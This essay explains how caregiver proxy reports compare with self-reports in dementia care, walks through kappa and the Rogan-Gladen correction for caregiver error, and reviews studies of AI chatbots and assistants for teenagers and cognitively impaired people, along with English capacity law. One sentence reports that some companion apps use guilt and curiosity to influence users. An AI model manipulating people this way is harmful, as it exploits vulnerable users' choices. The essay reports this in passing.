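*Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* shows these statistics in use and several of their pitfalls. The researchers recruited 726 residents for a trial in English care homes and used four quality-of-life questionnaires. Staff answered about nearly all the residents, relatives or friends answered about fewer than 200, and 377 residents answered for themselves.

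Residents and proxies both completed only one of the four questionnaires, the EQ-5D-5L, so it provided the only comparison between proxies' answers and the residents' own. Residents alone completed a nursing-home version of the QoL-AD. The QUALID, which asks about 11 kinds of behaviour, and the proxy version of the DEMQOL went only to staff and relatives.

| Questionnaire | Who is compared | Dyads or pairs | Weighted kappa |
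|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-5D-5L, five answers added up | Resident and staff | 377 | 0.12 |
| EQ-5D-5L, five answers added up | Resident and relative | 80 | 0.17 |
| EQ-5D-5L, five answers added up | Staff and relative | 166 | 0.32 |
| QUALID | Staff and relative | 159 | 0.31 |
| DEMQOL, proxy version | Staff and relative | 150 | 0.21 |

Staff and relatives can give similar scores on average while disagreeing about individual residents, as happened with the QUALID. On its scale from 11 to 55, staff gave residents an average of 22.5 and relatives gave the same residents 22.2, but kappa was only 0.31.

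The researchers also calculated kappa for the EQ-5D-5L index, which converts the five answers into one number, and got 0.004 for residents and staff. Kappa is a poor choice here because it is meant for a handful of categories and the index can take many values. Hussain and colleagues reanalysed the same trial and found an ICC of 0.14 for the index (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.25). The ICC is a fairer measure, but 0.14 is still poor agreement.

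In the study, 76% of residents reported no problems with washing and dressing, while staff said the same of only 14%. Some of this gap must come from comparing different people, because the residents' figure covers the 377 who could answer, and the staff figure covers all 726, including those too impaired to answer. But index scores for the same residents also differed widely, averaging 0.78 when residents answered and 0.53 when staff did.

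A reader also can't use those percentages to work out how often staff missed a problem that a resident reported. That requires matching each resident's answer with the staff answer about that resident and counting the combinations.

### From 100 dyads to a corrected figure

Suppose the clinic makes that count. Of the 100 recipients who can answer, 40 have an unmet need: they say they want more company than they get. Caregivers report this need for 30 of those 40 recipients and for 12 of the other 60.

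| | Recipient says unmet | Recipient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver says unmet | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Caregiver does not | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two totals, 42 and 40, are almost equal, although 22 dyads disagree. The other 78 agree, so agreement is 0.78. To find kappa, the clinic first calculates the agreement expected by chance. If the answers were unrelated, both members of a dyad would say "unmet" in 0.42 × 0.40 = 0.168 of dyads and neither would in 0.58 × 0.60 = 0.348, so chance agreement is 0.516. Kappa is (0.78 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516), or about 0.55.

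To correct caregivers' answers, the clinic needs to know how often caregivers make each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of unmet needs that caregivers report, here 30 out of 40, or 0.75. It is the same idea as the detection rate in the test with altered answers. Specificity is the share of recipients without an unmet need whose caregivers report none, here 48 out of 60, or 0.80.

Now the clinic turns to the 100 households where the recipient can't answer. Caregivers there report an unmet need in 50. Some of those reports are false alarms, and the caregivers have missed other needs. If the same error rates apply, the observed share is made up as follows:

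Observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the correction:

True share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the corrected estimate is (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. As a check, putting the original caregivers' 42% into the formula gives 40%, which matches the recipients' own answers.

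Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers. They show that the correction still works when the true share differs between the two groups, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

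A more obvious method lacks that advantage. The clinic might notice that 30 of the caregivers' 42 "unmet" reports were right (71%), and that 10 of the other 58 recipients also had an unmet need (17%). Applying those percentages to the second group gives 44% instead of 55%. But the 71% depends on how common the need was among the first 100 recipients. In a group where more people have the need, a larger share of the "unmet" reports will be right.

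The 55% is also very imprecise. The sensitivity was estimated from only 40 recipients and could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. The method that Lee and colleagues recommend accounts for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the second group, and gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 80%. The uncorrected 50% has an interval of about 40% to 60%, which looks more precise only because it ignores the caregivers' mistakes.

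Even if the 55% estimate is exactly right, the clinic can't tell from it which people have an unmet need. Of the 50 caregivers who reported an unmet need, about 41 would be right and nine wrong. Of the 50 who didn't, about 14 would have missed one. So the clinic could have the correct total and still be wrong about 23 people. It can use the estimate to decide how many volunteer visitors to recruit, but not whether a particular mother is lonely.

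### When the error rates do not carry over

The correction assumes that caregivers' error rates are the same for people who can't answer as for people who can. The clinic can't check this directly, because it has no answers from the first group to compare with the caregivers' answers. It can see how much the corrected figure depends on the assumption by repeating the correction with other error rates and the same observed 50%.

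| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 38% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 60% |

If specificity is 0.65 in the second group, 38% of recipients have the unmet need, and the correction to 55% has moved the figure away from the true value. Specificity could well be lower there, because a caregiver who sees her mother sitting silently may assume she is lonely, and caregivers under more strain tend to give gloomier ratings. But sensitivity could also be lower, because a mother who can't speak can't complain about her evenings. In that case, the true share could be as high as 75%.

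There is good reason to expect some change. In the trials that Hussain and colleagues analysed, people with missing answers had more severe dementia than those with complete ones. On a scale where 1 is mild, 2 is moderate and 3 is severe, those with missing answers averaged 2.42 and those with complete answers averaged 1.44. Agreement on the EQ-5D index between people with dementia and the relatives or friends who answered about them was also lower in more severe dementia. The ICC was 0.36 in mild dementia, 0.18 in moderate and 0.10 in severe, though the last figure is very uncertain.

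Recipients' answers probably become less reliable as dementia progresses, so this decline doesn't show that caregivers get worse. But it does make error rates from mild dementia a poor guide to severe dementia. The clinic should calculate the rates separately for mild and moderate cases. If specificity is 0.85 in mild cases and 0.75 in moderate ones, 0.65 is a plausible guess for severe ones. The clinic can also repeat the check with the same dyads every few months while the recipients can still answer, and use the latest rates.

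Recruiting more dyads would not remove the need to assume that the error rates carry over. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of AI answers, applied the same formula with 48 checked answers in each of two conditions. The interval for the corrected difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points. The researchers point out that a larger sample would narrow that interval but leave the assumption in place.

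Mistakes distort the corrected figure most when caregivers' answers are only weakly related to recipients'. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is 0.55 in the clinic's example, so any mistake in the numerator is multiplied by about 1.8. If the denominator were 0.20, the mistake would be multiplied by five. At zero, caregivers would report an unmet need equally often whether or not there was one, and no formula could recover the true rate from their answers.

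*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which correcting an AI judge's marks made the estimate worse. Two language models answered biology questions, and the better one was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead. The judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' marks with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. The shared rates didn't fit both models because the judge was much better at marking one than the other.

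Caregivers could cause the same problem when a clinic compares households with and without an assistant. Suppose 40% of recipients in both groups want more company. Caregivers without the assistant have the error rates measured above and report that 42% do. Caregivers with the assistant sleep better and hear fewer complaints, so their sensitivity drops to 0.60 and they report 36%. The raw figures show an improvement of six points, although the assistant hasn't changed how many recipients want more company. Correcting both groups' figures with the original error rates gives 40% and 29%, which increases the false improvement to 11 points.

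The clinic should therefore run a separate check in each group it wants to compare. When it can't, it should publish the uncorrected figures first, followed by a table like the one above. Leaving out recipients who can't answer for themselves would remove the need for correction, but the results would describe only the less impaired recipients.

The formula also treats the recipient's answer as the truth. This is reasonable when the question is whether someone wants more company, but less so when it is whether they need help with tablets, because many people with dementia say they manage alone when they don't. A caregiver who correctly reports the need would then be counted as raising a false alarm, and the correction would remove her report along with the real errors. For tablets, the clinic should measure caregivers' error rates against a pill count.

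### Converting a caregiver's score

Quality-of-life questionnaires produce scores rather than yes-or-no answers, so they need a different kind of adjustment. *Proxy reporting of health-related quality of life for people with dementia* (2020), the most ambitious attempt in dementia, presents a table that converts a caregiver's score on the proxy version of the DEMQOL into an estimated score on the patient's version.

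At 78 memory clinics, interviewers questioned 1,434 patients, while 1,030 family caregivers filled in their own form.

The researchers used a Rasch model, which places questions and reports on the same quality-of-life scale. Some problems, such as wanting to do something and not being able to, are common even among people who are doing well. Others, such as worry about keeping clean, tend to appear only when quality of life is much worse. The model estimates where each question belongs on the scale, then uses the answers to find the quality of life each report describes.

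The two versions had 15 questions in common. The researchers dropped three of these, along with four other questions about positive emotions, because they didn't fit the same scale. They used the patients' answers to fix the positions of the 12 remaining shared questions on the scale, then measured the caregivers' answers on that same scale. Overall, the answers fitted the model.

In the researchers' example, a total of 40 on the patient's version and 50 on the caregiver's version both correspond to 59 on a shared scale from 0 to 100. A clinic that has only a caregiver's total of 50 would estimate the patient's total as 40. The caregiver's version has 26 scored questions and the patient's has 23, so the ten-point difference doesn't mean that caregivers are too optimistic.

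The conversion table is useful for anyone whose records begin with patients' answers and continue with caregivers', since it puts both on the same scale. The researchers also say that it gives a reliable estimate of what the patient would have reported, but their results don't establish that. The table matches scores that describe the same level of quality of life, and a patient and her daughter may describe different levels. If the daughter takes a gloomier view than her mother of everything on the form, her converted score will also be gloomier than her mother's own. To test the claim, the researchers would have to convert each caregiver's score and compare it with what that patient said, and they don't report doing so.

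Patients and caregivers also tended to answer three questions differently, even when their reports described the same overall quality of life. The questions were about sadness, forgetting recent events and difficulty making decisions. The researchers kept all three because their earlier work suggested that adjusting for such differences barely changed the scores.

The table's more serious limitation is its sample. Everyone was attending a first appointment, about 41% scored 24 or more out of 30 on the MMSE or the equivalent on another test, and only about half later received a diagnosis of dementia. The researchers say they don't know whether the table works in severe dementia, or at what stage it stops working. Yet a clinic would most want to use it for severe dementia. Lapin and colleagues say that only the proxy version should be used at that stage, because so many of the patients' own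 answers are missing.

The researchers still recommend giving both versions whenever the patient can answer. Nobody has made a similar table for questions about an AI assistant, and the DEMQOL table can't be used for them because each question's position on the scale comes from answers to that question.

### What a published evaluation should state

If a company announces that 84% of family caregivers say its assistant helps people with dementia, a reader needs most of the following details to interpret that figure. The list combines Fiedler's advice on reporting corrected results with details that the health studies above left out or got wrong.

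1. **The product and its user.** The report should name the version and the dates of use, and say whether the recipient or the caregiver talked to the assistant.
2. **The caregivers.** It should give their relationship to the recipient, how often they were present when the recipient used the assistant, and what they or the researchers stood to gain from it.
3. **The question.** It should print the exact words, the period covered and whose view the caregiver had to give.
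4. **What caregivers saw.** A verdict based on transcripts is different from a general impression.
5. **Who could answer.** It should say how many recipients could answer, how many did, and why the rest did not. Results for people with and without their own answers should appear separately, and self-reports and proxy reports should never go into one average.
6. **Agreement within dyads.** For scores, readers need the mean gap, the limits of agreement, the type of ICC and the gap that the researchers had decided in advance to accept. For yes-or-no answers, they need the four counts from the cross-table.
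7. **Any correction.** The uncorrected figure should come first, followed by the sensitivity and specificity, the number and kind of dyads behind them, a confidence interval, and the result under other plausible error rates.
8. **Who checked the advice.** If no pharmacist or doctor did, the 84% is not evidence that the advice was correct.

If a company will release only one more thing, readers should ask for the four counts. They can use these counts (here 30, 12, 10 and 48) to calculate agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity, and then try the correction with their own error rates.

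## Deciding what to do when the recipient and the caregiver disagree

In the invented check of 100 recipient-caregiver pairs, 22 disagreed about whether the recipient wanted more company. A formula can adjust a total for these disagreements, but someone still has to decide in each of the 22 homes whether to arrange more company in the evenings.

Two studies have compared recipients' and caregivers' views of AI help, one with teenagers and one with people who have cognitive impairment. They show what recipients and caregivers disagree about, but not how often, because neither study counted disagreements within individual pairs.

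### Teenagers, parents and a warm chatbot

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and gave them two short conversations to read. In both, a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The relational chatbot answers warmly, tells the pupil that it cares and promises to be there at any time. The transparent chatbot gives similar advice in a more neutral tone and mentions that AI doesn't have feelings. The adolescents and parents then chose between the two chatbots.

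| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational chatbot | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent chatbot | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

Most parents made the same choice as most adolescents, although parents were about twice as likely to want the transparent chatbot. The percentages leave out anyone who was unsure or wanted neither chatbot, and more adolescents than parents wanted neither (27 versus 16). Among all 284 families, about 60% of adolescents and 50% of parents chose the relational chatbot.

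The paper says in one passage that parents chose a chatbot for their own use and in another that they chose one for their child. The questionnaire, printed in the supplement, asks which chatbot they would pick "for your child". It also labels the parents' options as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot, while the adolescents saw no labels. The word "honest" may have drawn some parents to the transparent chatbot, so the wording could account for part of the 15-point gap.

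Parents gave their own opinion rather than predicting their child's choice, so we can't tell whether those who chose the transparent chatbot knew that their child would prefer the other. The researchers also didn't match each adolescent's answer with their own parent's, so the percentages could fit a sample in which only about 15% of families disagreed or one in which 80% did.

The adolescents' preference doesn't show which chatbot would help them. On scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, those who chose the relational chatbot scored 51.3 for anxiety and 55.8 for stress, compared with 44.9 and 51.6 for those who chose the transparent one. Parents also rated family relationships as worse among those who chose the relational chatbot, though this rating is itself a proxy report.

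These figures have two plausible readings. Anxious teenagers may know what comforts them, or the teenagers most attracted to a chatbot may also be the most likely to become dependent on it. Kim and colleagues measured everything at one time, and nobody in the study talked to either chatbot, so the results can't show which reading is right. They note that they have no direct evidence of reliance.

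The paper also describes the adolescents as finding the two styles similarly helpful, which seems generous. They rated the relational chatbot 4.29 out of 5 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88. That gap was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the gap for trust, which was. The scores also reflect only how helpful a conversation looked to someone reading it. A parent who disagrees with a teenager about such a chatbot should accept the teenager's word on which style feels better, and find out separately what happens to the teenager's sleep and friendships when they use it.

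### Approval steps and missing complaints

Meng and colleagues found a sharper conflict over steps that require a relative's approval. When a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the system required a second person's face recognition. A 66-year-old woman complained that such designs were "big barriers" because they broke tasks she could manage alone into many steps and forced her to involve other people. A physician, however, valued human checks because such patients are vulnerable and a doctor is at least accountable.

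The physician and the two users were talking about different people, however. Each of the study's 14 caregivers spoke for someone the researchers could not interview directly. Eleven of those people were severely impaired and three moderately, whereas the strongest complaints came from people with mild impairment. The physician and the man could both be right, one about a patient with severe dementia and the other about himself. The study is good evidence against giving everyone the same approval step, but it doesn't show caregivers overruling the objections of the people they look after.

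Nearly all the participants with mild impairment described some conflict between safety and independence. In the accounts of people with severe impairment, such conflicts almost disappear. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that the design suited those people better, and they offer several other explanations:

- They used the systems less, often only when a problem came up, so they had fewer occasions to be annoyed.
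- They wanted less from the systems, such as a single prompt about what to do next.
- They had grown used to the restrictions or had lowered their expectations.
- Caregivers did the difficult steps for them and filtered the advice before they heard it.
- They could no longer recognise a restriction, compare it with anything better or put a complaint into words.

Some of these explanations are benign. One man with moderate impairment said that such limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. He could speak for himself, and his answer is a good reason not to assume that every quiet person is suppressing a grievance.

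The study's method also kept some complaints out of the results. The researchers interviewed no one with severe impairment and left out caregivers' guesses about feelings, so if a woman in that group hated her assistant, her hatred would have appeared in the results only if she showed it. Each stage also involved different people, so the study does not show any one person's complaints fading over time.

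A person's silence is evidence of approval only if she would have complained about something she minded. In an invented example, 50 people in a group of 100 mind an approval step. If they have mild impairment, 40 of the 50 might complain, leaving 60 silent people, of whom ten (17%) mind. If they have severe impairment, perhaps only five would complain, leaving 95 silent people, of whom 45 (47%) mind. That is close to the half that the clinic assumed at the start, so it has learned almost nothing from their silence.

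This silence can raise caregivers' ratings. Meng and colleagues argue that the more a design suppresses a user's participation, the better it may look in an assessment that relies on caregivers. The invented figures below compare two versions of the kitchen assistant over a month.

| | Version that asks the mother | Version that asks the daughter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the mother settled herself | 24 | 2 |
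| Times she objected or changed something | 9 | 0 |
| Missed tablets | 2 | 2 |
| Daughter's rating out of 10 | 6 | 9 |

A company that used only the daughter's rating would sell the second version. The mother takes her tablets equally well with either version, but with the second she decides almost nothing, and her daughter hears fewer arguments.

Meng and colleagues also recommend measuring participation by recording how often users start an exchange, whether they understand the answer, how often they challenge or change a suggestion, and how much control they feel they have. These counts can be ambiguous. Nine objections, for example, may mean that the mother is in charge or that the assistant is irritating, so the reviewer should look at what she objected to and whether the assistant then did what she wanted.

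### Finding the cause

A recipient and a caregiver may disagree because they have different information, standards or interests, or because of bias. If they have different information or standards, both can be right, so the clinic should look for the cause of the disagreement before it decides whom to believe.

Charamut and colleagues describe the Operations Triad Model, which separates informative disagreements from errors. The model is easy to misuse, because anyone can invent a flattering explanation after seeing the answers. According to *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, researchers use hypotheses about how the behaviour varies to justify treating a disagreement as informative. A clinic can do the same by writing down its prediction before it sees the answers. If the daughter is mistaken because she sees only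 the evenings, she and her mother should agree about the evening reminders and differ about the morning ones. If they differ equally about both, her visiting hours don't explain the disagreement.

Interests and standards are harder to separate because both often depend on a person's position in the family. *Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* points to differences in responsibility and power. The daughter will get the call if her mother falls, but it is her mother who has to live with any rule meant to prevent falls.

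The tests in this table are inferences from that research and from the earlier findings on caregivers. No one has tried them on disagreements about AI.

| Cause | What it looks like | Test | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different information | The daughter has never seen a morning reminder | Give both the same facts, with the mother's permission, and ask again | Use the answers they give once they know the same things |
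| Different standards | The daughter compares her mother with the woman she was ten years ago | Ask each "Compared with what?", then ask about one particular reminder | Keep both answers and record the standard beside each |
| Bias | The daughter's rating falls in weeks when she is exhausted, or the mother says whatever pleases the interviewer | Ask again on another day, with a different interviewer, and ask someone else who was in the room | Give less weight to the answer that moves when nothing else has changed |
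| Different interests | The daughter dislikes the calls that the assistant prompts | Ask whether she would feel the same if someone else took the calls | Solve her problem separately from her mother's |

It makes sense to test for different information first because that is easiest. But the tests can mislead. A care worker who agrees with the daughter may simply share her standards, and a mother whose answer changes from Monday to Thursday may have had a better day on Thursday. The disagreement may also have more than one cause, so showing both people the facts may reduce it without resolving it.

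A disagreement between recipient and caregiver is worth recording even when nobody can explain it. *Carer involvement in the assessment of personal recovery*, a Norwegian study of community mental health care, notes that clinicians may prefer a simple account from the patient alone. However, *The discrepancies in parent and teacher reports of children’s behavioral inhibition* cites research in which particular patterns of disagreement predicted poor outcomes, including suicidal thoughts in depressed adolescents. We don't know whether disagreements about an AI assistant predict anything, and a clinic can't find out if it keeps only the average of the two ratings.

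### The case for protection and the case for accepting risk

Some disagreements remain even when the recipient and the caregiver know the same facts and understand each other. For example, a daughter wants her mother to be safer, but the mother wants to be left alone.

The daughter can argue that some harm is permanent. If her mother faints after a second tablet and breaks a hip, changing the settings afterwards won't heal it. Her mother may also misjudge the danger, since many people with dementia believe they manage their medicines without help. Even healthy readers often accept poor medical advice when it is well written. An approval step gives a second person the chance to stop a mistake, and everyone knows who that person is.

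Protection can also preserve some freedom. Meng and colleagues point out that the man who needed a relative's face to change his reminder could at least keep using the system. Without that safeguard, a frightened family might take it away altogether. Some companion apps, as Kim and colleagues note, use guilt and curiosity to influence their users, so what a person wants from an AI is not always a free choice. A daughter who overrules her mother's wish to keep talking to such an app at midnight may be opposing the app's influence more than her mother's own wishes.

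The mother can answer that the protection burdens her every day, whereas the accident may never happen. Meng and colleagues cite the "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. Other adults can forget tablets, eat lunch at four and ignore good advice without their daughter's permission. If a diagnosis is enough to take that freedom away, the mother loses it years before she becomes unable to use it.

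Protections can also leave people less safe if they make people stop using the system. The man who could not change his reminder said he no longer wanted to use the system when he was tired and it kept questioning him. If the mother unplugs her assistant because of the approval step, she also loses the reminders to take her tablets. Families are likely to ask for too much protection, because they will blame themselves if a relative falls but may never notice that she has stopped trying to plan her own day.

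Neither side has much evidence about outcomes. Meng and colleagues did not measure whether approval steps prevented harm or whether people did better without them. The choice therefore depends on how serious and reversible the harm would be, whether the recipient understands it, and whether a milder measure would work. The answers differ between decisions, even for the same person. The case for accepting risk is very strong when a wrong reminder would only delay lunch, but much weaker when the risk is taking a second blood-pressure tablet.

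### What the law requires

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that an adult can make her own decisions until someone establishes that she can't. Before treating her as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her. They can't treat her as incapable merely because her choice is unwise or because of her age or condition. She can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate her choice. Retaining it briefly can be enough, so she may be capable of making a decision that she forgets later that day.

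Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, if she can't decide even with help, anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well. The Act doesn't define best interests. According to its official notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions that the person deciding must consider all the relevant circumstances, including her past and present wishes and feelings, and particularly anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. That person must also let her take part as fully as she reasonably can.

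Caregivers have a right to be heard, where practicable and appropriate, but the Act doesn't let them make the final decision simply because they are relatives. A daughter has more authority if her mother has given her a lasting power of attorney for personal welfare. Even then, she can decide only what her mother can't, or what she reasonably believes her mother can't, and she must follow the same best-interests rule. A clinic should also look for recent guidance, because the Act's two official codes of practice date from 2007 and 2008. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* describes both as out of date in significant ways.

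In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reads the UN disability convention as rejecting best interests as a test for adults. If significant efforts have failed to establish what someone wants, the Committee says others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences". It defends a right to take risks and make mistakes, but also asks for safeguards against undue influence, signs of which may include fear, threats, deception or manipulation. It wants countries to abolish systems in which one person decides for another. The English Act keeps such a system, and some courts have disputed the Committee's reading.

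The two standards often lead to the same result, because a person's wishes also count under the English Act. They differ when her wishes and her welfare conflict. Suppose the mother can no longer express a view but always hated being fussed over. The best interpretation of her preferences might be to leave the approval step off, even if the clinic thought she would be safer with it on.

Skowron, a legal scholar at the University of York, criticises the Committee for giving little guidance on what counts as a best interpretation, and argues that "best" should not simply mean "true". A clinic that uses the standard should therefore record its evidence and reasons, and should not present its interpretation as something the mother said.

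These rules for adults don't transfer directly to children. With limited exceptions, nobody can use the English Act's powers to act for someone under 16, and the Committee's objection to best interests concerns adults. But the disability convention requires respect for the evolving capacities of children with disabilities, which suggests giving a child's own decision more weight as the child becomes better able to make it. If an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old both want the relational chatbot and their parents don't, the parents have a stronger case for deciding for the 11-year-old. They would do better to agree limits with the 15-year-old, such as no conversations after ten at night. Both children should still get to say how the chatbot makes them feel.

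### Who prevails on what

The following procedure is an inference from the law and research above, and nobody has tested it. The first step is to narrow the dispute, because the question "Is the assistant good for her?" may cover four separate disagreements.

1. **Facts.** Check the usage record, count the pills or ask whoever was in the room. Neither the recipient nor the caregiver prevails by being more certain.
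2. **Correctness.** A pharmacist or doctor decides whether the advice was right. If it was dangerous, switch off that function immediately and discuss the rest later.
3. **Experience.** The recipient's answer stands if she can give one in any format. If the caregiver has seen signs of distress, ask the recipient again, but don't replace her answer with the caregiver's.
4. **Risk.** Find out whether the recipient can make this particular decision with help. If she can, she decides, unless she would put other people in serious danger. If she can't, choose the least restrictive measure that deals with the harm, follow her wishes as far as that measure allows, and set a date to reconsider it.

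The recipient has the last word on her own experience, but not on other questions, such as whether the assistant's help is correct. She may like an assistant that gives her wrong advice, or hate one that gets her tablets right. The clinic needs to record both how she feels about the assistant and whether it works, because an assistant that works but makes her miserable needs a different remedy from one that doesn't work.

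When the recipient can't decide for herself, the hardest part is choosing a measure. England's Mental Capacity Act allows a caregiver to restrain someone only to prevent harm, and only in proportion to how likely and how serious that harm is. Restraint under the Act means force or limits on movement, so locking a reminder setting doesn't count, but proportion is still a good guide. By that standard, a daughter who wants to approve every change to her mother's reminders is asking for too much if only changes to the tablet reminders could be dangerous.

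### When the recipient cannot say

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled on a related question in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). It held that adults who lack legal capacity can consent to care arrangements that confine them if they have a basic awareness of their situation and can show whether they are happy with it. The proposed code of practice that the court approved requires the person's wishes and feelings to go beyond "mere acquiescence". Nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. According to the passages reprinted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, a lack of objection is also relevant if the person can object or tacitly agree.

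A kitchen assistant raises the same problem of interpreting silence, though the analogy is limited because the assistant doesn't confine anyone. The British government's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff that compliance is not automatically consent. Staff should look at whether the person seems happy or distressed, refuses care or pushes people away, and compare this with what the person used to say and do, which may take several visits. They should also consider what might be keeping the person quiet, such as sedating medicine, fear of the consequences, pressure from others or a wish not to be a burden.

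For an AI assistant, a caregiver or member of staff could note:

- whether she moves towards the device when it speaks, or turns away, covers her ears or leaves the room;
- whether she refuses a tablet after the assistant's reminder but accepts it from a person;
- how she looks and sounds just before the reminder and a few minutes after it;
- who else is present, and whether she has taken anything that makes her drowsy;
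- what she used to say about machines, reminders and being told what to do.

Any of these signs may have another cause, so it helps to compare days with and without the assistant. Suppose the assistant gives the morning reminder on seven days out of two weeks and the care worker gives it on the other seven, in mixed order. The mother leaves the room on six of the assistant's days and on one of the care worker's. The tablet and the hour were the same every day, so they evidently aren't why she leaves. She may dislike the assistant's voice, or she may prefer company. The clinic could try a different voice, and if she still leaves, it should stop using the assistant for that reminder.

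If the observations conflict, the clinic shouldn't record approval. It should choose the option that is easiest to reverse, keep the tablets safe some other way and look again in a few weeks.

### Reaching a decision for the mother in the kitchen

Suppose the daughter asks the clinic to turn on family approval. The assistant would then need her approval, given on her phone, before answering any question about medicines or changing any reminder. Her mother, who can still answer simple questions, says, "I'm not having her run my kitchen."

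The clinic first checks what happened. The usage record for the past four weeks shows that the mother asked about a second tablet on six mornings. The pill count shows that she missed one tablet and never took a double dose. The daughter was therefore wrong that her mother sometimes took a double dose, and the mother was wrong that she never forgets.

The pharmacist reads the assistant's six answers and finds them all correct. The pharmacist explains that missing a tablet of this drug matters little, but taking a second one could make her faint.

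A staff member has been showing the mother three faces after some of the messages. She pointed to the smiling or neutral face after nine of ten ordinary reminders, but to the unhappy one after four of the five messages that told her to ring her daughter. The daughter had thought her mother didn't mind those messages, but the mother's answer takes precedence on this point.

With the mother's permission, the clinic shows her daughter the pill count and how many times her mother asked. The daughter stops worrying about past double doses but still wants the approval step. When asked whether she would want it even if someone else took the calls, she says yes, because she would never forgive herself if her mother fell. Their remaining disagreement is about risk and has little to do with the daughter's convenience.

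The clinic then considers the mother's decisions one at a time. She can explain what would happen if she moved her lunch reminder to two o'clock, so that decision is hers. Her decisions about tablets are harder to judge. On a calm afternoon, she understands that a second tablet could make her faint and can explain why in her own words. But on a morning when she is confused, she probably couldn't use that information, and nobody would be there to remind her.

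So the clinic asks her on the calm afternoon what she wants to happen on a morning when she is muddled. It offers her the approval step, a care worker who hands her the tablet at breakfast, or a dispenser that releases one tablet a day. She chooses the dispenser, because "it doesn't ring anybody". Staff write down her choice and her reason. This record will also be useful evidence of her wishes if she can't express them later.

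The clinic decides to keep family approval off and let the mother change her own meal and evening reminders. The dispenser controls the tablets, and with her agreement the pharmacist takes away the loose packets. When she asks about a second tablet, the assistant checks the dispenser and says whether today's has come out, instead of telling her to phone. The daughter gets a message only if the tablet is still in the dispenser at eleven, and the mother has accepted this. The clinic will ask them both again in four weeks, or sooner if the mother takes an extra tablet, misses two in a week or starts to object to the new messages.

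The decision would be harder if the mother refused the dispenser too. If she understood the danger on that calm afternoon and still refused, the clinic would have to respect her choice, even if it thought the choice unwise. It could ask her doctor whether a drug that is less dangerous in a double dose would suit her, and the daughter could keep trying to persuade her. If she couldn't understand the danger even with help, the clinic could install the dispenser in her best interests, since it would prevent serious harm and leave her in charge of everything else in the kitchen. If she then kept trying to force it open, the clinic would have to treat that as an objection and try the care worker instead.
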